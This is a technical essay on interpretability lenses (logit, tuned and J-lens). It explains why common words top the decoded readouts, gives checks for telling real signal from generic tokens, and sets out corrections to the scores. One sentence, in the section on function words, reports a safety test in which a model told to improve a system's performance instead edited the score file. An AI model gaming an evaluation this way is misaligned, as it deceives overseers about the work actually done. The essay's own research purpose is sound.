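The tuned lens is the only one of the three with a training loss, so problems with the loss affect it alone. That loss is the KL divergence, which multiplies each token's error by the probability $p(v)$ that the model gives the token. Suppose the lens gives two tokens half the probability they should have. A token whose correct probability is 0.2 adds $0.2 \times \log 2 = 0.139$ to the loss, while one whose correct probability is 0.001 adds only 0.0007, or 200 times less. An affine map can't fit everything, so training will favor accuracy on the tokens that are often probable. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* raises this concern about the tuned lens and tests it in 2025 experiments that leave common tokens out of the loss. The next section covers the result.

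Common words can also receive high scores for a reason unrelated to limited capacity. Suppose four texts have identical hidden states at an early layer. At the final layer, to use invented numbers, the model gives "the" a probability of 0.2 in all four texts, and gives 0.6 to "volcano" in the first, "glacier" in the second, "desert" in the third and "canyon" in the fourth. Since the lens receives the same input for all four texts, it minimizes its loss by predicting the average of the four distributions, which gives "the" 0.2 and each of the four nouns 0.15.

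"The" now ranks first, although it doesn't rank first in any of the four final predictions. A perfect lens would give the same list. The readout correctly summarizes what one can predict from this layer, but it is misleading as a list of what the hidden state represents.

The loss used to train the language model itself has a similar weakness, which can affect every lens. *LLM Biases* (2026) points out that errors on rare tokens contribute little to the overall loss, so training may stop while the model still predicts these tokens poorly. The optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights, can make this worse. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* found that one setting made the average probability of rare tokens in a small test model more than five times too low. The underestimate nearly vanished when the optimizer averaged over more past updates. It is unclear how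 much this matters for readouts from large models.

### Averaging over contexts

The J-lens averages the effects of small changes to a representation over many positions and contexts. This average favors some directions over others, even though the J-lens has no training loss. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) derives which directions it favors.

Suppose a nudge along either of two directions changes some quantity by 1 at each of the next two positions. A nudge along the first direction raises the quantity both times, so the average effect is 1. A nudge along the second raises it and then lowers it, so the average effect is 0. The second direction affects each position just as strongly, but it disappears from the averaged matrix. Effects can also cancel between contexts, for instance if a nudge has one effect in news articles and the opposite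 effect in computer code.

To state this in general, let $K_{c,\tau}$ be the Jacobian that gives the effect of a nudge in context $c$ on the final state $\tau$ positions later. For a nudge in direction $x$, with length 1, Ostrow and colleagues define three quantities:

$$a = \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\|K_{c,\tau}x\|, \qquad \rho_\tau = \frac{\mathbb{E}_c\|\mathbb{E}_\tau K_{c,\tau}x\|}{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\|K_{c,\tau}x\|}, \qquad \rho_c = \frac{\|\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}K_{c,\tau}x\|}{\mathbb{E}_c\|\mathbb{E}_\tau K_{c,\tau}x\|}$$

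The magnitude $a$ is the average size of the effect. It is large for directions that amplify across layers and whose effects last over many positions. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ is the fraction of the effect that survives averaging over positions, and the context coherence $\rho_c$ is the fraction of the remainder that survives averaging over contexts. Multiplying the three cancels the denominators and leaves

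$$\|J_\ell x\| = a\,\rho_\tau\,\rho_c$$

The J-lens therefore responds most strongly to directions whose effects are large and consistent across positions and contexts. Its formula doesn't include how much of the variation in the hidden states a direction accounts for. This fits the earlier finding that the J-lens's token directions account for no more than a tenth of that variation.

To see what this means for individual tokens, one can split $J_\ell$ into channels, as Wu and colleagues did with the unembedding matrix. Channel $i$ has an input direction $x_i$, an output direction $u_i$ and a strength $\sigma_i$. Leaving out the gains, the direction for token $v$ is

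$$d_v = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(u_i\cdot w_v)\,x_i$$

If a token's row of the unembedding matrix lines up with the outputs of the strongest channels, its direction is long, so its scores tend to be far from zero.

Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on small two-layer transformers trained on artificial sequences, each generated by three hidden variables. The theory predicted how the lens would rank these variables. When the variables differed in how long they persisted, the lens ranked them in the predicted order in every run. When they differed in how fast they rotated through their possible values, it did so in every run at one layer and in all but one run at the other. The results for context coherence were noisier but also followed the predicted order.

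These artificial sequences contain no function words, so they do not directly show whether averaging favors generic tokens in real text, but there is a plausible argument that it does. If a model has a direction that raises all common words together, a small shift along it may have much the same effect in any text and at any position, which would give the direction high coherence. The rows of common tokens would align with its output, because tokens with similar average probabilities have similar positions along the direction that Cho and colleagues found. The J-lens would then give common tokens long directions.

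When a hidden state promotes a function word for grammatical reasons, however, its effect often changes quickly from position to position, and averaging would weaken it. For example, "the" may be very likely at one position and almost impossible at the next, where a noun should follow. Ostrow and colleagues give a document's topic as an example of information that changes slowly and word type as an example of information that changes quickly. They also propose a variant of the J-lens that picks out fast-changing effects, and suggest it could help researchers study syntax.

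Both arguments could be right. Averaging would then remove much of the grammatical information behind "the" while keeping a general preference for common words, so "the" would be less informative in a J-lens readout than in a logit lens readout. Discourse markers might lose less information than articles, since a contrast can make "but" or "however" more likely at several later positions.

One weakness of the second argument is that the averages in the theory start one position after the nudge, while the original J-lens also includes the effect at the same position. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* finds that same-position effects are among the strongest in Qwen3-8B, especially in later layers. Leaving them out lowered a score for recovering intermediate concepts from 18.7 to 15.0. Because these effects are not averaged over later positions, they may well preserve grammatical information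 about the next word. Measuring $a$, $\rho_\tau$ and $\rho_c$ along the directions for "the", "however" and "volcano" in a real model would be a more direct test than any of these arguments.

### Rare words and fragments have other causes

Unlike "the" and "and", rare fragments such as the earlier "vah" and "valea" usually appear because the hidden state doesn't use the same coordinates as the final layer. The logit lens assumes that it does, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls this assumption the main limitation of decoding into the vocabulary. The assumption often holds for the residual stream, but it holds less well for components inside a layer or for models whose coordinates rotate a lot from layer to layer.

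If the coordinates don't match, the scores are close to random, and the highest-scoring tokens are mostly rare ones because most of the vocabulary is rare. Function words make up about 3% of GPT-2's vocabulary, so ten tokens drawn at random would include 0.3 of them on average. Tokens with long rows are also more likely to score high, since the scores of a random state vary in proportion to the length of the row.

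Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) encountered a similar problem in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. They wanted to label attention heads, the components that move information between positions, with the tokens each head handles most strongly. Rescaling all rows of the unembedding matrix to the same length reduced the scores of tokens that were hard to interpret. Subtracting the average row first preserved the statistical properties related to token probability. Row length and token frequency are therefore partly separate problems.

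The J-lens is meant to correct the mismatch in coordinates, but it also works poorly in early layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the directions for all tokens collapse into a small part of the space. The scores then depend on only a few properties of the hidden state, so the lens can't separate many different concepts. It is unclear whether the lens misses content at these layers or whether they contain nothing the model could put into words.

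Correcting for word frequency doesn't fix mismatched coordinates and can make the list look worse, because it moves rare tokens up. In one of the artificial text collections in *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, removing the leading unembedding direction shifted the decoded list from common tokens towards rare ones. A better map or a later layer is a more promising remedy. But a list of rare tokens doesn't prove that the coordinates are mismatched. Even when they match perfectly, a state that points away from the frequency direction lowers the scores of common words, which moves rare ones up.

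Word fragments can also be meaningful. For example, "black" may be the first part of "blackmail". Neither a frequency correction nor a better map can supply the rest of the word, so it makes sense to check whether a fragment could be part of a longer word that fits the text before dismissing it as noise.

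## Deciding whether a common word is a real signal

A common word in a readout can be what the hidden state encodes. If the model is about to write "the", a lens meant to predict the next token should list it. A state that sets up an objection may have no better one-word description than "but". The causes in the previous section are reasons to suspect common words, but they don't show that any particular one is noise.

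### Common words in the early layers

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* measures where in the network common words appear. It covers GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The inputs are paragraphs from English Wikipedia, cut off at a random point between two words. Some run to several sentences, while the shortest are fragments like "Volume production". At every layer, the tuned lens supplies the top prediction for the next token, and the paper sorts these predictions into four groups by how common the token is in Wikipedia:

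| Frequency rank of token | Share of Wikipedia text |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 23–25% |
| 11–100 | 16–20% |
| 101–1,000 | 16–21% |
| Above 1,000 | 35–40% |

In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens make up more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer, but only about a third of the model's final predictions. Tokens outside the 1,000 most common start at about 10% of predictions, and their share roughly quadruples by the end. The other three models show a similar trend. About 80% of the first-layer predictions from the most common group differ from the model's final predictions, as do nearly all of those from the rarest group.

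The paper calls this pattern "Guess-then-Refine". After one layer, a hidden state contains little information about the preceding text, because the model has had few chances to move information between positions. Without context, the best prediction for the next word is a very common one. According to the paper, the model starts with such a prediction and revises it as information about the context builds up.

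The paper also classified each model's final prediction by part of speech and recorded the first layer at which the tuned lens ranked it first. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, this happened around layer 5 on average for determiners such as "the", and around layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives.

Finding "the" at an early layer doesn't prove that the model is already predicting an article. A broken lens that ranked "the" first for every text at every early layer would also appear to find it at layer 1 whenever it was the final prediction, and would never find a noun that early. The paper links the early determiners to the general preference for common tokens. A better test would also count false alarms, meaning how often "the" ranks first at layer 5 when the model ends up predicting something else. There are clearly many false alarms at the first layer, since 80% of the most common group's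 predictions there are later overturned.

### Whether the common words come from the lens

If the tuned lens itself adds the common words, they reveal nothing about the model. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* argues that these words reflect the information in the early hidden states, and supports this with two experiments and a more general argument.

For Pythia-6.9B, the paper averaged the probability of each token over many texts. The tuned lens's averages at early layers matched those of the final layer, so the lens doesn't give common tokens too much probability overall. However, a lens that ignored the state and always returned the model's average distribution would also pass this test, as it would the bias measure described earlier. Such a lens would rank the same common token first for every text. "The" makes up 4% to 5% of the corpus, and a token with a 5% probability can rank first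 every time if no other token has more.

Common tokens dominate only in early layers, but this could easily be an artifact of the training loss. The general argument against this is that an artifact should appear at every layer, because the same loss trains the lens at each of them. But a bias in the loss matters most where the lens can't fit everything. Near the end of the network, the hidden state almost determines the output, so the lens doesn't have to sacrifice accuracy on rare tokens to get the common ones right.

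The other experiment retrained the tuned lens for Pythia-6.9B with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, so that it counted about as much as a token ranked between 101 and 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers, as it had been before the change. Tokens that actually rank between 101 and 1,000 appeared far less often. The paper concludes that the frequency of "the" comes from the hidden states, not the lens.

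This rules out the simplest version of the objection, in which "the" ranks high only because errors on "the" add a lot to the loss, but the loss could still favor common tokens as a group. A tuned lens applies one map to the whole hidden state, with no separate setting for each token, and the other nine of the ten most common tokens kept their full weight in the loss. Tokens of similar frequency have similar positions along the frequency direction that Cho and colleagues found, so a change that raises "and" and "of" will probably raise "the" too.

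There is also something odd about the result. Suppose the factor of 1,000 applies to the term for "the" in the KL divergence. The lens then gains almost nothing from predicting "the", and does better by giving its probability to other tokens. If $w_v$ is the weight on token $v$ and the lens could choose every probability freely, its best choice would be

$$q(v) = \frac{w_v\,p(v)}{\sum_u w_u\,p(u)}$$

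For a hypothetical model probability of 0.2 and a weight of 0.001, this gives $0.0002/0.8002$, or about 0.00025. The retrained lens should therefore have ranked "the" much lower, but its rank barely changed. Either something kept the lens from lowering "the" alone, or the reweighting worked differently, for instance by skipping most training positions where "the" comes next. If it skipped those positions, the lens would still have learned to predict "the" from all the other positions where the model gives it some probability. Masking the ten most common tokens, or weighting every token by the inverse of its frequency, would be a stronger test.

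Neither version of the masking experiment tests whether the early predictions depend on the text. The measurement by Gurnee and colleagues mentioned earlier suggests that they don't on Claude Sonnet 4.5, since the tuned lens's advantage in the early layers comes from its fixed vector $b_\ell$. If the lens for Pythia works the same way, "the" ranks first because of a vector the lens learned in training, and calling it the model's guess is misleading. Nobody seems to have made this measurement on Pythia, but it would be simple to decode a layer's average hidden state, or replace each state with one from an unrelated text, and see whether the top token changes.

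*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* includes one experiment that doesn't rely on a lens. The researchers took the hidden state from a question about whether a text is positive or negative, and copied it into the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter from A to D when they copied at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied at a later one. The switch came at about the depth where the tuned lens's top tokens first matched the permitted answers. The same was true of GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, but not of Llama 3 8B. The tuned lens therefore tracks something real in the middle of the network. But the experiment is about answer options, so it doesn't show where "the" at layer 1 comes from.

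Under either explanation, if "the" ranks first at an early layer of a tuned lens, it would probably have ranked first for almost any text. Its rank in a single list is therefore weak evidence about the text being read.

### The logit lens shows the opposite pattern

When the same paper applied the logit lens to the same models, common tokens were a minority of the top predictions in early layers, and most of these predictions came from the group with ranks above 1,000. The paper attributes this to essentially the same mismatch of coordinates described in the previous section.

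The usual complaint that readouts fill up with function words is therefore not true of every lens at every layer. The table combines these results with what Gurnee and colleagues saw on Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Lens | Early layers | Middle layers | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Mostly rare tokens and fragments | Intermediate concepts, but only in the later part | Next token |
| Tuned lens | Mostly the ten commonest tokens | The model's eventual output | Next token |
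| J-lens | Noisy and hard to interpret | Intermediate concepts | Next token |

There are exceptions. In the Gemma example at the start, the logit lens listed "been", "not" and "a" well before the last layers. Generic tokens in the middle layers of a tuned lens can also be correct, as in the earlier prompts where a period or a line break came next.

### Discourse markers as evidence

A discourse marker can be more informative than an article because it describes how two statements relate. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains a well-controlled example. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no accepted right answer, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food costs low. When the model had a clear preference, they prefilled its answer, writing the beginning themselves so that it chose the other option.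 The token "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens readout right after the words "Option A" or "Option B".

"BUT" was much weaker when the prefilled answer matched the model's preference, named the wrong capital city, or had a cost-of-living campaigner choose higher food costs. The base model, which is the same model before assistant training, also showed much less of it on the same prefilled answers. A generic token would have appeared about equally in all these conditions.

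"BUT" also wasn't a prediction of what the model would write, because it was strongest where the model rarely objected openly. When the prefilled answer was an option the model didn't prefer, the model went on to argue for it in 88% of cases and ended its turn in 11%. In the one remaining case, it backtracked only to say that it has no preferences. After the factual errors and the campaigner's strange choice, where "BUT" was weaker, the model nearly always corrected itself or stopped, and it argued for the prefilled answer only 3% of the time.

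The same readouts contained other words for conflict, including "although", "despite" and "false". These also appeared after the factual errors and the campaigner's choice, in both the base model and the assistant, so they suggest a conflict of some kind, while "BUT" is more specific to a violated preference. Without the control conditions, a reader couldn't have seen this difference.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret "BUT" as an internal objection that doesn't appear in the model's answer. The controls directly support a narrower claim, that something in the hidden state distinguishes these answers from the others and the J-lens decodes it as "BUT". The researchers didn't test whether removing the "BUT" direction changes the answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the model uses that direction.

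Another example, this one with an intervention, comes from a J-lens fitted to Qwen3.6-27B on 25 sequences of text. Four Chinese tokens, with meanings such as "what does this mean" and "this sentence", appeared when the model read poems, jokes, crossword clues and other text that was ambiguous or lacked context. The tokens consist largely of common words, and English would need several tokens for each. After the line "the drummer boy kept the marching column in line,", they appeared just before the model seemed to recognize a poem or song. When the researchers put "A poem:" before the line, the tokens mostly disappeared and genre names replaced them.

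To test whether these tokens matter, the researchers pushed the model's hidden states away from the tokens' directions. Given the sentence "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the model normally explained the pun on "beat". After the intervention, it praised the egg's nutritional value. Across 50 responses per prompt, the intervention made the model recognize puns, rhymes and requests for wordplay less often, while pushing away from a random token's direction had little or no effect.

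A gentler intervention, which only removed each state's component along these directions, generally had no effect. The researchers suspect that the J-lens directions only approximate the ones the model uses, so part of the signal survives. A stronger intervention can overcome what remains, but it may also disturb other things, and a comparison with random tokens can only partly rule that out.

They found a similar effect for a token meaning "most likely", which often appeared when a question had several reasonable answers. When asked where John went after running out of pencils, the model normally listed several places. With the token suppressed, it said he went to the stationery store. Across five such prompts, the unmodified model committed to a single answer less than 12% of the time, and it did so significantly more often after the intervention.

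Such examples seem to be uncommon. The researchers also ran an automated search for tokens that both recurred across many texts and revealed something about the model's processing. Most of the frequent candidates were predictable from the surface of the text, and only a handful passed all the filters. A recurring word that looks meaningful is therefore still suspect.

### Function words as places to read from

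Readers can easily mistake research on function words in the text the model reads for evidence about function words in the list the lens returns.

Zhang, Lin and Li (2025), in *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens*, propose that a model collects much of its information about the context at function words in the input. Under their "function token hypothesis", when the model is in use, the hidden states at function tokens activate the features of the context that best predict what comes next. During training, the difficulty of predicting a content word after a function token drives the model to learn new features. They define function tokens by frequency alone, as the 122 most common tokens (including punctuation), which together make up 40% of a large training corpus.

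To test the first part, Zhang and colleagues ran about 5 million tokens of text through Gemma2-9B and used a sparse autoencoder to split the hidden states into about a million features. They then recorded which features each token activated at least once. At a middle layer, the ten most common tokens together activated 76% of the features, and the period alone activated 51%. But the 15 most common tokens make up 22.6% of the corpus, so a period could activate many more features than "Tokyo" just by occurring more often. Comparing tokens over equal numbers of occurrences would be more convincing.

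Zhang and colleagues' case studies don't have this problem. In the prompt "Answer the question in Chinese: What is the capital of Russia?", a feature for speaking Chinese first became active at "Chinese", and a feature for Russia at "Russia". Function tokens, including the colon, "the" and a line break, then reactivated such features. They also changed the hidden state at a single function token, the line break at the end of the prompt. Switching on the Chinese feature there made the model answer "Where is Mount Fuji?" in Chinese, and switching on the Russia feature instead made it answer "Russia".

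Their training experiments suggest a possible reason. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the average loss for predicting a content token was 4.27 after a function token and 3.08 after another content token. Predicting what follows "the" or a period requires more of the context, so training may lead the model to gather that context at those tokens.

If the hypothesis is right, researchers shouldn't skip function words when they decide where to apply a lens. In one safety test described by Gurnee and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance but instead edited the file with the scores. In the sentence where the model decided to edit the file, the J-lens gave an informative readout, "realistic", at function words that were uninformative themselves.

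Gurnee and colleagues saw something similar with their "oracle lens", which uses a trained model to describe a hidden state in short phrases. At most positions, the phrases looked like continuations of the text, but at periods, line breaks and closing tags, they often commented on the situation. This doesn't make "the" more meaningful in a readout, because the hypothesis is about what the hidden state contains when the model reads "the". A readout with "the" at the top may only mean that the model will write "the" next.

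### Words that name grammar

"Noun", "pronoun" and "adjective" are about grammar, but they are content words. If "pronoun" appears in a readout, that is a specific finding, just as "spider" would be, and it shouldn't be confused with an actual pronoun such as "it".

Gurnee and colleagues tested when such labels appear. Before giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage, they asked it either for the word that would come next, which had to be an adjective, or for that word's part of speech. When asked for the word, the model correctly produced an adjective, "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the J-lens readouts anywhere in the passage. When it was asked for the part of speech, adjective-related tokens appeared at three positions. The same pattern held for the word "past" in a passage that called for the past tense. Four other passages, which tested dialect, register, grammatical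 number and tone, gave similar results, although a label occasionally appeared at a few positions when the question didn't ask for it.

In each case, the model's next word had the right property, so the model must have represented that property under both questions. Another experiment confirmed this for tense. The output of a linear probe (a direction fitted to detect one property) rose by six standard deviations on past-tense sentences, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking.

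When Gurnee and colleagues decoded sparse autoencoder features, those for syntax and formatting mostly produced tokens unrelated to their apparent function. A state that encodes "a noun must follow" might promote a particular noun, an adjective or nothing recognizable, so the absence of "noun" from the decoded tokens doesn't mean that the model fails to represent grammar. This is another reason not to read "the" or "of" as the name of a grammatical feature.

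### A procedure for a single word

If "but" appears near the top of a readout, a researcher can use the following checks to judge whether it is informative. They are ordered from least to most effort, and the first three are often enough.

1. Look at the layer. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens is mostly noise in the first third of the network and turns into a next-token prediction after about 92% of the depth. Other models can have different or less distinct boundaries. With a tuned lens, a common word in the early layers deserves almost no weight. If "but" holds its place over several neighboring layers in the middle, it deserves more.

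2. Compare token positions. A word that appears at every position in the text is probably generic. "BUT" was interesting because it appeared right after the model had committed to an option. Periods, commas and line breaks are good places to look, since states there may summarize what came before, but they are also places where conjunctions often follow. A word there needs the next check more than most.

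3. Check what the model is about to write. If "but" is also among the model's own top ten predictions at that position, the simplest explanation is that it's the next word. The readout is then correct, but adds nothing to the ordinary output. For a sparse autoencoder feature, which isn't tied to one position, Gurnee and colleagues use a similar rule. They look at the places where the feature is most active and treat it as an output feature if the actual next token is among its top ten decoded tokens more than 10% of the time.

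4. Change one thing in the prompt. The new prompt should keep the wording and the position as similar as possible while removing the supposed cause. For "but", that could mean replacing a statement the model disagrees with by one it accepts. If the word stays just as strong, the supposed cause doesn't explain it. The comparison should use ranks or scores, because a word can stay in the top ten while its score falls sharply. It also helps to include a prompt with a different kind of conflict, such as a factual error, since this is what separated "BUT" from "although". A direction such as the Assistant Axis has no prompt to change, so its readout has to be compared with those of other directions. "Either" and "or" would be suspicious if unrelated directions produced them too.

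5. Intervene on the word's direction. If suppressing "but" changes how the model deals with the disagreement, and suppressing an unrelated word by the same amount doesn't, the direction probably matters. The outcome to measure is the model's behavior, such as whether it commits to one answer, because suppressing "but" will make the model write "but" less often in any case. If removing the direction has no effect, the word may still be informative, as the puns in Qwen showed. In that case, the fourth check is the best evidence available, and it can support the claim that the word reflects a difference between the prompts, but not that the model uses it.

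## Correcting the scores before ranking

Checking words one at a time is slow, so a researcher with hundreds of readouts can instead correct the scores of the whole vocabulary and rank it again. These corrections don't remove any words, so "but" can still rank first if the hidden state promotes it strongly enough. However, each correction relies on an assumption about how generic tokens get their high scores, and if that assumption is wrong, the new ranking can be worse than the old one.

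### Subtracting an average

To remove the part of a token's score that is the same for every text, one averages the hidden states of many unrelated texts at the same layer, which gives $m$, and scores only the deviation from it:

$$z'_v = w_v\cdot(h-m)$$

In the invented volcano example, the score for "the" falls from 6.1 to 0.1 and the score for "volcano" falls from 5.0 to 4.0, so "volcano" now ranks first. This correction is usually the best one to try first because it needs no word counts and has no strength parameter to tune.

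One can also average the readouts instead of the hidden states. If $z_v(h)$ is the lens's score for token $v$ before softmax, and $h_1,\ldots,h_n$ are the reference states, then

$$z'_v(h) = z_v(h) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_v(h_i)$$

Subtracting $m$ from the state and subtracting the average readout from the scores are equivalent for a purely linear lens, but normalization makes them differ. GPT-2's normalization adds a fixed vector after rescaling the state, and this vector raises the scores of common words. Subtracting $m$ before normalization leaves that effect in place. The effect of the tuned lens's vector $b_\ell$ remains for the same reason. Subtracting the average readout removes the fixed vector's effect exactly and that of $b_\ell$ approximately.

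Averaging readouts also keeps a few very long hidden states from dominating the average. In an invented example, one state of length 3,000 contributes as much to $m$ as 60 states of length 50 that all point the same way. The first tokens of a text often have unusually long states, which is why *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) skips the first three when it computes the average length of a model's hidden states.

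The evidence for subtracting $m$ comes mostly from steering. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) found that hidden states are typically offset from zero in a consistent direction, and that subtracting the offset makes steering vectors work better. On GPT-J, subtraction helped at the best layer but not at every layer, and how narrow a cone the states occupied at each layer didn't predict where it helped. It therefore makes sense to compare corrected and uncorrected readouts at each layer.

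*RBCorr* (2026) applies a similar idea to a model's answers. It averages the log-probability of each permitted answer, such as "Yes" and "No", over many questions and corrects for the difference between the averages. If the dataset contains equally many of each answer, an unbiased model should favor both equally, so the right result is known. Readouts have no such standard, because "the" is more likely than "volcano" in most texts. Subtracting the whole average therefore gives a list of the tokens that the hidden state promotes more than usual, which may differ from the tokens the model is likely to write.

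A researcher who still wants to predict the output should remove only the lens's error. Belrose and colleagues point out that anyone who knew which tokens the logit lens underrates could profit in the long run by betting on them, so its scores can't be the model's best estimates at that layer. Subtracting the lens's average score for each token and adding the final layer's average roughly corrects the error, and leaves "the" as prominent overall as it is in the model's real predictions.

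Subtracting an average fails when the reference texts are badly chosen, because it removes whatever they have in common. If they are all conversations with an assistant, it removes any sign that the model is acting as an assistant. When the hidden state comes from a conversation but the reference texts are all encyclopedia articles, "you" and "I" will probably rank near the top simply because conversations contain more of them.

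### Contrasting two matched prompts

The reference can also be a single prompt that differs from the first in only one respect. The score is then

$$z'_v = w_v\cdot(h_A-h_B)$$

Subtracting one prompt's hidden state from the other's cancels the component that all hidden states share, along with everything else the two prompts have in common, such as their format and most of their wording. The researcher has to assume that the remaining difference is the one of interest. If one prompt is also longer or more formal, the list will reflect that too. The difference between two single states is also noisier than the difference between one state and a large average, so it helps to average over many pairs.

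*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* compares two models instead of two prompts. For each token position, it averages the difference between a model's hidden states before and after training on a narrow topic, then decodes the average with the logit lens.

This doesn't always work. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) used the logit lens on steering vectors extracted from fine-tuned models. For a model trained to behave cautiously, the top three tokens at layer 22 were a Chinese word for "reduce", a Kannada word for "less" and a Hindi function word for "if" or "when". All three scored 0.08, so their order means little. The researchers judged that many of the top ten tokens at layers 20 to 29 fitted the theme of risk or safety, but the vectors for the other tasks didn't appear interpretable.

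The Assistant Axis is also a contrast. Yoo and colleagues averaged the model's ordinary states over 50 questions and subtracted the average of its states while it played one of 30 characters. Anything the two groups of states share cancels out, so a shared component can't explain why "either" and "or" appear in the Tamil readout. The two words could reflect a real difference in style, if the ordinary assistant lays out alternatives more often than the characters do, or they could be noise. Two separate extractions of the English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.969, but two extractions of the Swahili axis only reached 0.886. When an axis is noisy, tokens with long directions can rank high by chance. Ranking by cosine similarity would reduce this effect.

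The lowest-scoring tokens in a contrast can also be as informative as the highest. Yoo and colleagues found mostly Chinese literary terms at the role-playing end of the axis. For the Chinese version of the axis, "adherence" appeared at the assistant end and "really" at the role-playing end. "Really" would look like filler in an ordinary readout, but here it could reflect how the role-played characters talk.

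### Subtracting log frequency

If common words score high because they are common, one can subtract a multiple of their log frequency:

$$z'_v = z_v - a\log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the token's relative frequency in a large corpus and $a$ sets the strength of the correction. Since $\log p_v$ is negative, the correction raises every token's score, and it raises the scores of rare tokens the most. In an invented example, "the" has a score of 6.1 and a frequency of 0.05, "volcano" has a score of 5.0 and a frequency of 0.00001, and a meaningless word fragment has a score of 1.0 and a frequency of 0.0000001.

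| Strength $a$ | "the" | "volcano" | Fragment | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 1.0 | "the" |
| 0.5 | 7.6 | 10.8 | 9.1 | "volcano" |
| 1 | 9.1 | 16.5 | 17.1 | Fragment |

"Volcano" ranks first for any $a$ between about 0.13 and 0.87, but the fragment already overtakes "the" at 0.39. A real vocabulary contains thousands of rare fragments, and some will score fairly high by chance, so the usable range is probably much narrower. Overcorrection replaces common words with junk, which is easy to miss because the new list no longer looks generic.

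If $z_v$ is a log-probability, the corrected score at $a=1$, $z_v-\log p_v$, is the logarithm of how many times more likely the token is here than in general. In the example, the model gives the fragment about 1/160 of the probability of "the", but "the" is 500,000 times as common in text, so the fragment's probability is much higher relative to its frequency. This correction fails because the scores of very rare tokens aren't accurate enough for the comparison. Errors on these tokens barely affect the loss during training, so the model isn't trained to score them precisely.

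The frequencies of rare tokens are unreliable too. A token with a frequency of 0.0000001 occurs once in 10 million tokens on average, so a corpus of that size may well not contain it. If its count is zero, its bonus is infinite. Adding a small constant to every count prevents this, but a mismatched corpus can still distort the ranking. With counts from the lowercase book collection mentioned earlier, "The" would get the bonus of an extremely rare token and might top every list.

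One way to choose $a$ is to fit a line that predicts the scores from log frequency and use its slope. The corrected scores then have no correlation with log frequency, but rare tokens dominate the fit because they make up most of the vocabulary. A better way is to try several values on prompts with a known intermediate concept and check the chosen value on other prompts. Each lens and layer needs its own value. In the early layers of a logit lens, where the lists already contain mostly rare tokens, the best value may be zero.

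Classifiers have a similar problem when some categories are much more common than others, and a standard remedy called logit adjustment also uses the logarithms of the frequencies. Removing GPT-2's fixed vector promotes rarer words and makes the generated text more diverse, and Kobayashi and colleagues compare this to logit adjustment. Such a correction can also push the right token far down the list, as it did in the GPT-2 test described earlier.

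At the final layer, subtracting log frequency with $a=1$ is close to subtracting an average readout. The frequency correction uses the logarithm of a token's average probability, while the average readout uses the average of its log-probability. The latter is lower for topical words like "volcano", so subtracting it raises their scores more. The average readout also gives each token its own correction, measured on the lens itself. The frequency correction assumes that a single value of $a$ fits the whole vocabulary.

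### Removing directions of the unembedding matrix

If a few of the unembedding matrix's channels carry most of the preference for common words, one can remove their directions from the hidden state before scoring it. Let $V_k$ contain the directions of the $k$ strongest channels as columns. Then

$$z' = W(I-V_kV_k^{\top})h$$

where $W$ includes the gains from the normalization. For a J-lens, $J_\ell h$ takes the place of $h$, because the directions belong to the coordinates of the final layer.

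The invented four-token model from the first section illustrates the effect. Its state was (2, 1, −1), and "spider", "the", "web" and "however" scored 4, 3, 2.5 and 0. Suppose the correction removes the second coordinate. "Spider" and "web" have a zero there, so they keep their scores, while "the" falls to 2 and "however" to −1. "Web" now ranks above "the". But if the second coordinate represented a contrast between two statements, the correction would also have removed the evidence for "however".

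*Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* tries this with $k$ set to 0, 1, 4 and 8. It decodes the vectors that individual MLP units add to the hidden state, and looks up how common the 16 highest-scoring tokens are. The main test covers three training runs of a 405-million-parameter model. In each layer, the 16 units with the strongest link between what activates them and what they add form the "core", which the test compares with three control groups of the same size.

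Before any directions were removed, the median frequency rank was 9,249 for the core and between 11,033 and 12,159 for the controls, so the core promoted more common tokens than the controls did. Removing more directions narrowed the gap. Removing the first direction left a median of at least 99.9% of each vector's length. A direction that makes up almost none of a vector can therefore still affect its list, because a strong channel multiplies even a small component by a large number.

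These lists already had few function words, since a median rank of 9,249 is far from the ranks of "the" and "and". When a language model sorted the core's lists by type, it classed only 4% as lists of common words and 45% as lists of word parts. In the smallest models, two of the three control groups had more common tokens than the core. The experiment therefore shows that leading directions affect how common the decoded words are, but not that removing them makes a readout more accurate. Still, decoding at several values of $k$ takes little compute, and a word that stays near the top at 0, 1, 4 and 8 doesn't depend on these directions.

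### Results from text embeddings

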